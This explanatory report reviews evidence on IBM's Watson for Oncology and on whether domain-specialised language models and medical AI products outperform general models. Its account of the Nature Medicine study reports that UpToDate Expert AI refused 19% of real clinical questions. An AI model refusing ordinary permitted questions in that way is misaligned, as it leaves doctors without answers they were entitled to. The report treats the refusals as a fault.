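Most of the research on Watson for Oncology measures concordance, the share of patients for whom Watson's advice matches the treatment chosen by local doctors, usually a tumour board of specialists who decide together. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 such studies from China, South Korea, Thailand, India and the United States. The results vary too widely for a single figure to mean much, so the table gives the lowest and highest concordance in the review for each of six cancers.

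| Cancer | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 23.2% (South Korea, 95 patients) | 93% (India, 638) |
| Colon and rectum | 40% (China, 25, colon only) | 91% (China, 250) |
| Lung | 65.8% (China, 149) | 92.4% (South Korea, 405) |
| Stomach | 11.9% (China, 42) | 87.7% (South Korea, 65) |
| Cervix | 50% (China, 14) | 72.8% (China, 246) |
| Thyroid | 48% (South Korea, 50) | 77% (South Korea, 207) |

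Some of the spread in agreement rates comes from how studies define a match. Most count one if the doctors chose a treatment that Watson either recommended (green) or listed for consideration (orange). *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), the stomach-cancer study with the highest figure, found 87.7% agreement on that basis, but only 41.5% when it counted only the treatments Watson recommended. Small samples add to the spread, since the percentage from a study of 14 patients can vary widely by chance.

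The rest has a lot to do with money and local practice. Among Chinese patients with metastatic breast cancer, agreement was 27.5%, and about 40% of the mismatches arose because Watson recommended a class of drugs that Chinese regulators had not yet approved. In South Korea, agreement on metastatic colorectal cancer was 64.2% until the national insurer began paying for biologic drugs, which target particular molecules. Korean doctors switched to them while Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy, and agreement fell to 20.3%. In an unpublished study at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, oncologists agreed with Watson about a third of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy it.

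Older and simpler software often did better on this measure. Wu and colleagues also reviewed eight studies of decision-tree programs, which follow published guidelines branch by branch. In seven of them, the programs agreed with the specialists in at least 81% of cases, and in one German study of prostate cancer they agreed in 99%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Watson, because most of those programs came from Europe and were compared with European doctors, while Watson reflected one New York hospital's practices and was compared with doctors in Asia. But IBM was selling Watson in Asia, so agreement with doctors there was the relevant test.

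Even high concordance with the tumour board would not have shown that Watson helped patients. If Watson always agreed with the board, patients would get the same treatment as without it. Watson could improve treatment only where it disagreed with the doctors and was right, and concordance counts every one of those cases as a failure.

A few researchers have also looked at survival. In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a Chinese study of 235 patients with stomach cancer, those whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. The two groups probably differed from the start, so Watson's advice may not explain the gap. Patients who are frail, or who cannot afford the standard drugs, are less likely to receive what Watson recommends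 and also tend to die sooner. Wu and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a colorectal cancer study, in which patients with advanced disease were less likely to receive treatment that matched Watson's advice and also had worse survival.

Watson may have been more useful to doctors who were not specialists. In an American study of 88 breast-cancer cases, specialists in blood cancers chose treatments that matched Watson's advice 60.7% of the time without seeing it and 88.5% after seeing it, while breast-cancer specialists stayed at 80.8%. So Watson could move non-specialists towards the choices of Memorial Sloan Kettering, which would be an improvement for many patients. But the study did not measure whether those patients did better, and people are likely to move towards a recommendation they have just seen even when it is poor.

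A randomised trial could have shown whether Watson's advice helped patients. STAT reported in 2017 that IBM had run none, and that every published study but one came from a paying customer, included IBM staff among its authors, or both. Andrew Norden, who had recently left his job as a deputy health chief at IBM, saw no need for a trial and asked whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. But unlike the benefit of a parachute, the benefit of a second opinion that usually repeats the first is not obvious.

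### Which explanation fits both products?

Commentators have blamed Watson Health's failure on the data, the choice of problem, the marketing, the procurement and the immaturity of the technology. Each played a part somewhere, but an explanation should cover both cancer products, and that weakens the case for some of these factors.

Poor procurement was only part of the reason Watson Health failed. It helps to explain how MD Anderson spent $62 million before anyone stopped the project, but Watson for Oncology also disappointed hospitals that bought it in the ordinary way, for $200 to $1,000 a patient. Better purchasing rules in Texas would have saved money at MD Anderson but would not have changed the outcome in Copenhagen.

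Marketing did more damage, because IBM promised a machine that would find new treatments and then delivered one that repeated existing ones. Selanikio defends the product on roughly these grounds in *The Shaming of Watson*, arguing that the results were promising and that some of STAT's criticisms were silly. He has a point, since doctors in Taiwan valued the quick access to survival figures, and S. P. Somashekhar, an oncologist at Manipal Hospitals in India, said that his tumour board could discuss only one case in six and that Watson could advise on the rest. If IBM had sold Watson as a reference tool for overstretched hospitals, it would have been embarrassed less often. But the business would have been far smaller than IBM wanted, and keeping the product up to date with local drug approvals would still have taken a lot of work.

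The technology was immature. Watson read medical notes so unreliably that a clinician had to check what it extracted, and at Jupiter a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details by hand. Today's language models are much better at reading notes, but someone would still have to decide on the right treatment when experts disagree.

The remaining explanations are data and the choice of problem, which are hard to separate. IBM tried to fix its data shortage in 2016 by buying Truven, which had 100 million patient records, for $2.6 billion. These were largely insurance claims, which show what a hospital billed for but contain little about the tumour or the reasons for a treatment. More records of what doctors had done would have made Watson better at imitating doctors, but the best hospitals had no use for that. Staff at Bumrungrad, a hospital in Bangkok, taught Watson the Japanese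 guidelines they used for stomach cancer, and the doctors then saw little point in having Watson repeat them.

IBM's choice of problem was the main reason Watson Health failed. Nobody could check the answers quickly, and the customers best able to pay already had the expertise IBM was selling. Hospitals like UB Songdo could have gained the most, but they had the least money and were the least able to notice a mistake. With a different problem, Watson Health might have succeeded despite its weak data and immature software, as XCON did, because XCON's users could see straight away whether the parts of a computer fitted together.

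### The sale, and why Watson did not lose to a general model

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics products to Francisco Partners, a private-equity firm. The companies did not publish the price, but press reports put it at more than $1 billion, less than half of what IBM had paid for Truven alone. The products were mainly ones IBM had acquired, such as Truven's claims database, a drug reference and software for medical images. The sale did not include Watson for Oncology. The new owner renamed the business Merative.

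ChatGPT came out ten months after that announcement. By then, the buyers who turned Watson down had gone back to their own doctors and guidelines, so Watson's failure is not evidence that general models beat specialised ones.

IBM sold Watson to banks and manufacturers as well as hospitals, as one technology that could learn any field. But each customer got something closer to a new specialised system. Watson needed months of training for every new cancer, and consultants had to fit it to every new client. By 2017, those consulting costs were driving potential clients away, according to a report by the financial firm Jefferies that STAT cites.

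## Do language models trained for one field beat general ones?

A language model trained for one field usually does better in that field than the general model it started from, but worse than the best general model available at the time. A medical model can do both on the same test, so people sometimes cite the same results for and against specialisation. The clearest exceptions are small systems trained for one fixed task, some of which have easily beaten the best general models.

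The first prominent comparison came from finance, a few months after ChatGPT's release.

### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, the financial data and news company, wanted a model that would be the best available on financial tasks and competitive on everything else. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting model, which has 50 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. Training took about 53 days on 512 specialised chips. *FinGPT* (2023), which describes an open-source alternative, estimates that this cost $2.67 million.

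Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis supplied only about 5 billion of those tokens. Most of the financial text came from websites that the company picked for their financial content. Under the usual rule for matching training text to computing power, the team needed about 1.1 trillion tokens, but it had only about 700 billion. The team decided against filling the gap with general text because finance would then have made up less than half of the mixture.

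BloombergGPT beat three general models, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM, by wide margins on financial tasks. The Bloomberg team did not test it against ChatGPT, and GPT-4 came out in the same month as their paper. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT with both models later that year. The table gives the five tests that have a score for BloombergGPT. Its last column gives the score of a small model trained only for that task.

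| Test | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports (ConvFinQA) | 43.4 | 59.9 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company | 75.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

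The ConvFinQA scores are percentages of correct answers. The others are F1 scores, which balance how many of the right items a system finds against how many wrong ones it includes.

In ConvFinQA, a model answers a chain of questions about a company's accounts, such as how fast profit grew between two years. BloombergGPT scored 33 points below GPT-4. It also scored below ordinary crowd workers, who got 46.9% right, and financial experts, who got 89.4%. Li and colleagues copied BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper because the company had not released the model, so the set-ups may have differed a little, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap between the two models.

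Financial training still helped. BloombergGPT beat the three older general models on four of the five tests and nearly tied with the best of them on the fifth. On ConvFinQA, it beat the best of the three by 7 points, but GPT-4 beat that same model by 40, so a year or two of progress in general models had raised scores several times as much as training on Bloomberg's financial text.

### Where small models won

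The last two rows of the table show the opposite result. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, scored highest at sorting commodity headlines into categories such as "price up" and "price down". It scored 95.4, against 86.0 for GPT-4.

The gap was even larger for finding the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements. A conditional random field, an older statistical method that labels each word partly by the labels of its neighbours, scored 82.7, while GPT-4 scored 56.7 with 20 worked examples in its prompt. But the conditional random field won only when its training documents resembled the test documents. After training on general text, it scored 17.2, lower than GPT-4 with no examples. A fine-tuned model also beat GPT-4 at identifying how two named entities are related, by 56.3 to 46.9.

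Both winners are narrow systems for tasks with a fixed set of labels and plenty of labelled training examples. A company with such a task in 2023 was right to train a small model, which would also have been much cheaper to run. GPT-4 did better on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning. These results are three years old, and *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that recent models score near the maximum on most of the older, narrower finance tests, so BERT's lead on headlines may well have shrunk.

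### Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

Google's medical model of 2023, Med-PaLM 2, came from fine-tuning a finished general model. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, started from Google's PaLM 2 and trained it further on about 193,000 medical questions with answers, nearly all from exam question banks. Its best score on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, was 86.5%. Its predecessor had scored 67.2%. Doctors also compared its answers to about a thousand consumer health questions with answers written by other doctors, and preferred Med-PaLM 2's on eight of nine criteria. (Its answers tended to be longer, which may have helped.)

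The same paper includes GPT-4's scores from an earlier Microsoft-led study. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not released, with no medical fine-tuning, scored 86.1% on MedQA, about five questions behind Med-PaLM 2. Across nine multiple-choice medical tests, each model scored higher on four, and they tied on the other. The public version of GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA.

That November a team at Microsoft, which sells access to GPT-4, raised the public model's score to 90.2% without changing its parameters. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, called their method Medprompt. It needs a stock of practice questions with known answers, and works like this:

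1. GPT-4 works through each practice question, writing out its reasoning and then an answer. The software discards every question that GPT-4 got wrong, since the reasoning is then suspect, and stores the rest.
2. When a new exam question arrives, a second model turns its text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software has done the same for the stored questions, and picks the five whose numbers are closest.
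3. GPT-4 receives those five questions, with the reasoning it wrote for them, followed by the new question. It reasons its way to an answer.
4. The software repeats step 3 until it has five answers, shuffling the answer options each time because GPT-4 slightly favours some positions. The most common answer wins.

When Nori and colleagues added Medprompt's parts one at a time, written reasoning raised the MedQA score by 3.4 points, and the example questions and the vote raised it by about 2.2 each. The split depends on the order in which the parts are added. GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples used its own reasoning and 83.8% when they used reasoning that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2. Medprompt equalled or beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine tests. It ran the model five times per question, compared with 44 for Google's most elaborate method.

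None of the steps is specific to medicine. On eight exams in other subjects, including law, accounting and nursing, the method raised GPT-4's score by 7.3 points over asking the question alone, compared with 7.1 points on the medical tests.

Medprompt is good evidence that a buyer did not need a medical model to get the best exam score in 2023, but weaker evidence that medical training is useless. The method drew examples for its prompts from a large bank of medical practice questions, the same sort of material Google had used for fine-tuning. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were also different models to begin with, so the result doesn't show what medical fine-tuning would have done for GPT-4. Nori and colleagues suggested that prompting and fine-tuning might work well together.

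Google's next medical model, Med-Gemini, reached 91.1% on MedQA in 2024. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1-preview, a general model trained to reason at length before it answers. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples and no special prompting. Adding five example questions lowered its score. Taking a vote over several attempts still helped, but most of Medprompt had become unnecessary within a year. So few wrong answers remained that MedQA could no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

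### Better than the base model, worse than the best

Newer medical tests leave more room to distinguish the strongest models. The broadest, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks, from exam questions and dose calculations to open-ended advice for patients. It ranks the models by win rate, which reflects how often a model does better than the others. On the tasks with checkable answers, general models took the first seven places. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with a win rate of 66.3%, followed by GPT-5.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, came eighth.

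Warner and colleagues also compared each of six medical models with the general model it was built from, and the medical models did well. Google's MedGemma, a medical version of its small open-weight model Gemma, beat plain Gemma at both sizes. Baichuan-M2 also beat its base, but it had reasoning training that the base lacked, so its medical training may not explain all of the gain. AntAngelMed's gain is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 3.5 points in the text and 0.2 in a table. Only Baichuan-M3 scored below its base on the checkable tasks, by half a point, and it scored clearly higher on the open-ended ones.

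*MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 452 difficult published cases, with scans, laboratory results and other images, by having them choose the final diagnosis from a list. In cardiology and respiratory medicine, three small medical models beat the general ones, averaging 64.1% against 60.0% for five leading commercial models and 46.2% for general open-weight models about ten times their size. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had captured links specific to these specialties, such as how a heart tracing corresponds to events in the heart.

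That may be right, but the evidence is slight. The 398 English cases cover eight specialties, or about 50 each, so a four-point lead in one specialty would be about two cases per model. The specialty may have had only 13 cases, because all three averages are exactly what 13 cases would produce, and the lead would then be about half a case per model. Across all the English cases, the three medical models averaged about 35%, the commercial models about 62%, and two senior physicians 72%.

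*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 2,900 finance problems, such as compound-interest calculations. A program generates each problem and its worked solution from a template, so the scoring covers a model's steps as well as its final answer. The paper's abstract says that models fine-tuned for finance or mathematics can substantially narrow the gap to frontier models, but its introduction says that small fine-tuned models achieve only limited gains. The scores better support the introduction, since the best finance model, Fin-R1, scored 58.1, while Qwen-2.5, a general model of the same size, scored 60.4 and GPT-5-mini scored 67.2.

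Another finance model, DianJin-R1, allows a closer comparison because its developers fine-tuned it from that same Qwen-2.5 model. It scored 52.0, well below its base. Yet in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), which tests whether models can find mistakes in financial documents, DianJin-R1 beat Qwen-2.5 overall. Its F1 score was only 15.8, however, while GPT-4o scored 38.0 on financial reasoning errors alone, one of GPT-4o's weaker categories. The paper concludes that the base model's ability largely limits what fine-tuning can achieve.

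Putting the results side by side shows why both camps can find support in them.

| Specialised model | Test | Base model's score | Specialised model's score | Best general model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Medmarks, checkable | 32.1 | 37.8 | 66.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | Medmarks, checkable | 46.1 | 50.2 | 66.3 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Medmarks, checkable | 60.3 | 59.8 | 66.3 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Medmarks, open-ended | 51.6 | 56.8 | 63.9 |
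| HuatuoGPT-Vision | MEDSYN, English | 33.9 | 38.7 | 64.6 |
| Lingshu | MEDSYN, English | 33.9 | 36.9 | 64.6 |
| DianJin-R1 | FinChain | 60.4 | 52.0 | 67.2 |

The specialised model beats its base by 3 to 6 points in five of the seven rows, but trails the best general model by 6 to 29 points in all seven. Researchers can compare the two middle columns of scores to see whether medical training teaches a model anything. The last column is more useful to a hospital choosing what to buy, unless something prevents it from using the best general model.

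Canadian privacy rules make it hard for hospitals to send patient data to outside servers, and Alberta's health service has told staff not to put such data into unapproved AI programs (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*). A hospital under these rules needs a model small enough to run on its own machines. For such a hospital, a specialised model that scores 5 points higher than an equally small general one could be worth having.

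Training a model for one field does not always make it better in that field. Wang and colleagues tested 17 small models and found that the general ones did better than the medical ones. The two groups were badly matched, since some of the medical models were old or built for unrelated jobs such as simplifying text. But the study also included Llama-3 and a medical version of the same size, and the general version scored higher on all three question-answering tests, with 59.7% against 57.2% on MedQA.

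Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found the same with a later Llama model on medical vocabulary, where one would expect medical training to help. The general version picked the right definition of a term 76.1% of the time, against 74.1% for the medical version, a gap that could be due to chance. The general version's lead was larger, 58.8% to 53.1%, when the task was to identify whether a term in a patient's notes was jargon. The medical version tended to label everything in a clinical note as jargon, and it was overconfident in its wrong answers.

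The most useful comparison would be between a frontier model and a copy of it with medical training. Warner and colleagues expect medical training to improve the best general models too. That seems plausible, since it improved most of the weaker ones, but none of their medical models started from one of the top five. Companies that keep their best models' parameters private decide who can train them further, so outsiders mostly have to start with an open-weight model, as Harvey did with Kimi K3.

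### What the extra training adds

Further training on a field's text can teach a model to sound like a specialist without teaching it many facts. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a model with under a billion parameters that its developers trained further on medical text. Its perplexity on medical documents, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, fell by half. But it then scored 27.9% on a medical exam with four options per question, barely better than guessing.

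*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) trains several sizes of Qwen-2.5 on increasing amounts of medical text and compares each with the next-larger general version. The gap kept narrowing as training continued, and the larger models closed more of it. The smaller models made much of their improvement early, with a fraction of the computing. Medical training therefore works rather like an increase in size, which explains why a small medical model can beat general models of its own size and still trail a far larger frontier model.

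Retrieval is a cheaper way to supply facts than specialised training. *MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier trials. When the models worked from memory, AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher than those of Gemma, the general model it is based on. When software supplied the underlying studies, neither human experts nor AI judges found a significant difference between the two models.

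Tests on the MEDSYN cases gave a similar result with images. When Chen and colleagues replaced the scans and charts with experts' written descriptions, the general model that HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu are built on scored 16.6 points higher. Medical fine-tuning had added 3 to 5 points. A hospital with a fixed budget would probably gain more from giving a general model good information than from retraining one, at least for tasks where the information exists in writing.

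### Had the models already seen the questions?

Developers train general models on enormous amounts of internet text, which can include exam questions. A model may have memorised the answers to questions in its training data, which would inflate its score and could make general models look better than they are.

Google could check whether test questions had leaked into Med-PaLM 2's training data because it had the training text of the underlying model. Singhal and colleagues counted a question as leaked if all of it, or a passage of at least 512 characters, appeared in that text. By that standard, 0.9% of the MedQA questions had leaked, but 48% of those in a medical genetics test had. Med-PaLM 2 scored slightly higher on leaked questions in six of the nine tests. The difference was statistically significant only in the Indian medical entrance exam MedMCQA, where it was 4.6 points and about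 a fifth of the questions had leaked. That would raise the overall score by about 1 point, which matters because Med-PaLM 2 and the unreleased GPT-4 were only 1.4 points apart on that exam. However, the check did not look for the answers, so many of the leaked questions may have appeared without them.

Nori and colleagues had no such access to GPT-4's training text. They held back a fifth of the questions while designing Medprompt, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest (91.3% against 90.6%). This shows that they had not tuned the method to particular questions, but GPT-4 may still have seen the questions in training, as they acknowledged.

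Questions written after a model's training data ends are a better safeguard against leakage. The Microsoft team tested o1-preview on Japan's medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after the model's training data ended. The model answered 98.2% of the 275 questions correctly, in Japanese. The pass mark is about 80%. *JFinBench* (2026) does the same for finance with 321 questions from six Japanese professional exams held in 2026, and can be updated as new exams appear. On this benchmark, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed Claude Fable 5 by 12 points, which suggests that general models still differ a good deal in specialist knowledge even where leakage is unlikely.

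Neither exam study shows how specialised models would have done on the same fresh questions. FinChain comes closer because its program fills each template with new numbers, so no model can have memorised the answers. Frontier general models still led on FinChain, and the finance models did worse than an ordinary general model of the same size. Leakage may have inflated general models' scores on the older exams, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they outperform specialised ones.

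### AI models as judges

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they are a poor test of whether a model gives a worried patient good advice. Researchers increasingly use another language model to mark open-ended answers, which is much cheaper than paying doctors. However, that model may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own.

Warner and colleagues used two judges for most open-ended tasks, pairing OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with a model from Google or xAI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 ranked first and second, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had led on the checkable tasks, ranked eighth. Bias towards models from the judge's own company may explain some of OpenAI's lead, but it cannot easily explain Gemini's low ranking, since a Google model was often the second judge.

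The choice of judge matters more for the medical models, since Baichuan-M3 beat its base only on the tasks that AI models marked. Medical training may have made it better at explaining things to patients, which a multiple-choice test would not measure. The training may also have taught it a style that AI judges score highly. Doctors could mark a sample of the same answers, without knowing which model wrote them, to check whether the gain came from better explanations or from style.

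In MEDSYN, GPT-5 graded the models' lists of possible diagnoses, and the closely related GPT-5.2 came first. On the multiple-choice question about the final diagnosis, which needs no judge, GPT-5.2 came fourth. GPT-5 may have favoured a similar model when grading, but it also wrote the wrong options for the multiple-choice questions, using its own list of likely diagnoses, and this may have made those questions unusually hard for similar models.

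Marking by program is also biased against answers in the wrong format. Warner and colleagues noticed that small and medically fine-tuned models were especially prone to ignoring formatting instructions, so they wrote a more forgiving marker to count correct answers. FinChain's marking depends on finding numbered steps in each answer, so layout may explain some of the finance models' poor scores there, but it is unlikely to explain most of the difference. When Xie and colleagues examined answers to 200 of the problems by hand, they found that Finance-Qwen, one of the finance models, got most of them wrong, and that mistakes in financial concepts and arithmetic outnumbered formatting problems.

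## Do specialised products serve professionals better than general chatbots?

Doctors and lawyers mostly use AI through products that combine a language model with retrieval from medical journals or case law and an interface built for the profession. Makers of medical products often don't disclose which model they use, and it may well be a general one. A product can therefore beat a general chatbot even if training a model on medicine adds little, because its advantage may come from the sources it retrieves.

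In June 2026, two research groups compared specialised medical products with general models and got opposite results. In one study, general models gave better answers than two leading medical products. In the other, one of those products clearly beat the general models, though its maker helped run the study. The medical products did better in a separate test of how often AI advice could harm a patient. In a comparison in law, specialised products and general models performed almost equally.

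### The Nature Medicine study

OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from the medical literature and cites the papers it used. Individual American doctors can use it for free, and advertisers pay for much of it. The company estimates that 40% of the country's doctors use it. UpToDate Expert AI adds a language model to UpToDate, a medical reference work from the publisher Wolters Kluwer. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at the hospital system NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared these two products with three general models in a paper published in Nature Medicine on 12 June 2026.

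The study had three stages. The systems first answered 500 of the MedQA exam questions. They then answered 500 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published with doctors' marking criteria, and three AI models marked the answers. In the last stage, they answered 100 questions that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's in-house version of GPT. Twelve doctors marked these answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors marked each answer. The table combines the scores in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* with those in *Medicine*, Dennstädt's article for the German technology site heise.

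| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google's AI search summary | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models led at every stage, though not always by much. On MedQA, Claude got only three more questions right than OpenEvidence. The last column reflects worse on the products, since both scored slightly below the free summary that Google puts above its search results.

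The medical products were probably older than the general models they were compared with. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a preprint posted by the same group in December 2025, compared the two products with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The products scored 89.6% and 88.4% on MedQA in both the preprint and the published study. The most likely explanation is that the researchers kept the products' exam answers from September and November 2025 and replaced only the general models, perhaps because they had to type every question into the products by hand. The age difference probably didn't decide the outcome, since the general models of 2025 had also scored higher on average.

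The 100 real questions are the strongest part of the study. The doctors saw no significant difference in safety between the systems, though they often noted important omissions in OpenEvidence's answers. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, while the general models refused 1% to 3%. Refusals waste a doctor's time, but they are a different fault from poor answers. If the doctors gave every refusal the lowest mark, the answers UpToDate did give averaged about 3.7, as good as those of the general models.

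### The study of OpenEvidence's own questions

Palmer (2026) reports in the STAT article *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that, three days after the Nature Medicine paper came out, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers whether they would like to run a comparison. The group posted its preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), less than two weeks later.

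The researchers took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week of June and sent them to 149 practising American doctors, matched by specialty. For each question, the doctor saw two unnamed, identically formatted answers side by side, from two systems picked at random from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The doctor then said which answer was better, or that they were about equal, on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

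Feng and colleagues report win differences, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. Doctors rated OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7% and equal in the rest, a win difference of 30.3 points. In the main analysis, which averages over all three rivals, OpenEvidence's win difference was 24.7 points for accuracy and between 26 and 39 points for the other four qualities. Claude and Gemini had win differences close to zero for accuracy, and GPT-5.5's was minus 21.1 points.

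OpenEvidence kept its lead in several checks. It led on accuracy by 22.6 points among doctors who had no OpenEvidence account, and by 17.2 points when its answer was the shorter of the two. The second check matters because doctors tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. When the researchers counted only answers that doctors had called "much better", the lead on accuracy shrank to 9.6 points, so many of the differences doctors noticed were small.

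OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis was 38.8 points, for quality of sources, even though the doctors in that analysis saw the answers without citations. They must have judged the sources from how the text referred to them, for instance by naming a medical society's guideline, so the scores may reflect an authoritative style as much as good sources. Among doctors who did see the citations, the lead was 59.3 points, but the citations may also have revealed which answer was OpenEvidence's.

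Doctors who saw the same pair of answers did not agree very strongly either. The paper measures agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0% when raters agree no more than by chance and 100% when they agree perfectly. It was between 23% and 38% for four of the qualities and 9% for ease of checking. The paper calls the higher figures "moderate to high", which is generous. This disagreement makes individual ratings noisy but would not by itself favour OpenEvidence.

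### The two designs compared

The table compares the last stage of the Nature Medicine study with the preprint. The Nature Medicine study's funding entry comes from the group's December preprint.

| | Nature Medicine study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 that NYU doctors had asked an in-house GPT | 620 that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, lightly reworded by an AI model |
| Judges | 12 doctors | 149 doctors in 36 states, matched by specialty |
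| Method | Marked each answer from 1 to 4 | Compared two answers |
| Blinding | Judges did not know the system | Judges and statistician did not know the system |
| Medical products | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Who paid | Government and charitable research grants | OpenEvidence paid the judges |
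| Published data | Marking criteria and sample questions | All questions, answers and ratings |
| Better-rated side | General models | OpenEvidence |

Each study used questions that doctors had put to the kind of tool that won. Doctors learn what a tool is good at and ask it those questions. An NYU doctor who wanted a drug dose may have looked it up elsewhere and asked the in-house GPT more open-ended questions, and OpenEvidence's users may do the reverse.

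### The charges against each study

OpenEvidence sent Nature Medicine's editors a letter demanding that they retract the paper and apologise (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Its main scientific objection was that general models had been trained on the test questions and answers. Daniel Nadler, its chief executive, said that OpenEvidence had chosen not to train on them. The company also objected to HealthBench's marking, citing an answer of its own that lost 20% for not using a particular email header. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, similarly complained that AI judges "tend to reward family resemblance".

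These objections are partly valid for the first two stages of the Nature Medicine study. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski found from the published review record that the journal's reviewers had raised similar objections, and that the researchers added the 100 real questions in response. But the objections don't apply to those questions, which nobody had published and which doctors marked. OpenEvidence's criticism of exam scores also fits poorly with its own marketing. In 2025 it advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, and in September 2026 it announced the first perfect score on MedQA itself, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

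The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said that the NYU authors had asked for automated access to OpenEvidence to power a medical AI of their own, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it refused. Oermann replied that he and his colleagues stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as the university and the journal required. Outsiders can't easily check the company's account. Even if it is true, doctors who did not know which system they were marking would have been hard to influence, although the authors did choose the questions. (The December preprint does disclose that Oermann consults for Google, whose model came first at two of the three stages.)

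The preprint by Feng and colleagues has a more obvious conflict of interest, which its authors declare. None of them works for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors who completed it. Feng analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. The group published all the ratings, so others can check the arithmetic, but not how the doctors who replied differ from those who didn't. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors and 149 finished the survey, a completion rate of 1.2%. Doctors who answer an email from an AI company may well be unusually fond of AI answers, but it isn't clear that this would favour OpenEvidence, since all four systems in the study were AI.

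### Why the results differ

Both groups offer the source of the questions as the explanation. Oermann told STAT that NYU doctors tend to ask GPT short questions and that the OpenEvidence questions were far longer. That is hard to reconcile with the random sample of 20 that Feng and colleagues print, in which every question is one sentence or less, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

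Both groups used HealthBench questions, which allows a closer comparison, but their results still conflict. Feng and colleagues had doctors compare answers to 187 of the questions, and the doctors preferred OpenEvidence by 14 to 28 points, depending on the quality they were judging. In the Nature Medicine study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 marks below every general model on HealthBench.

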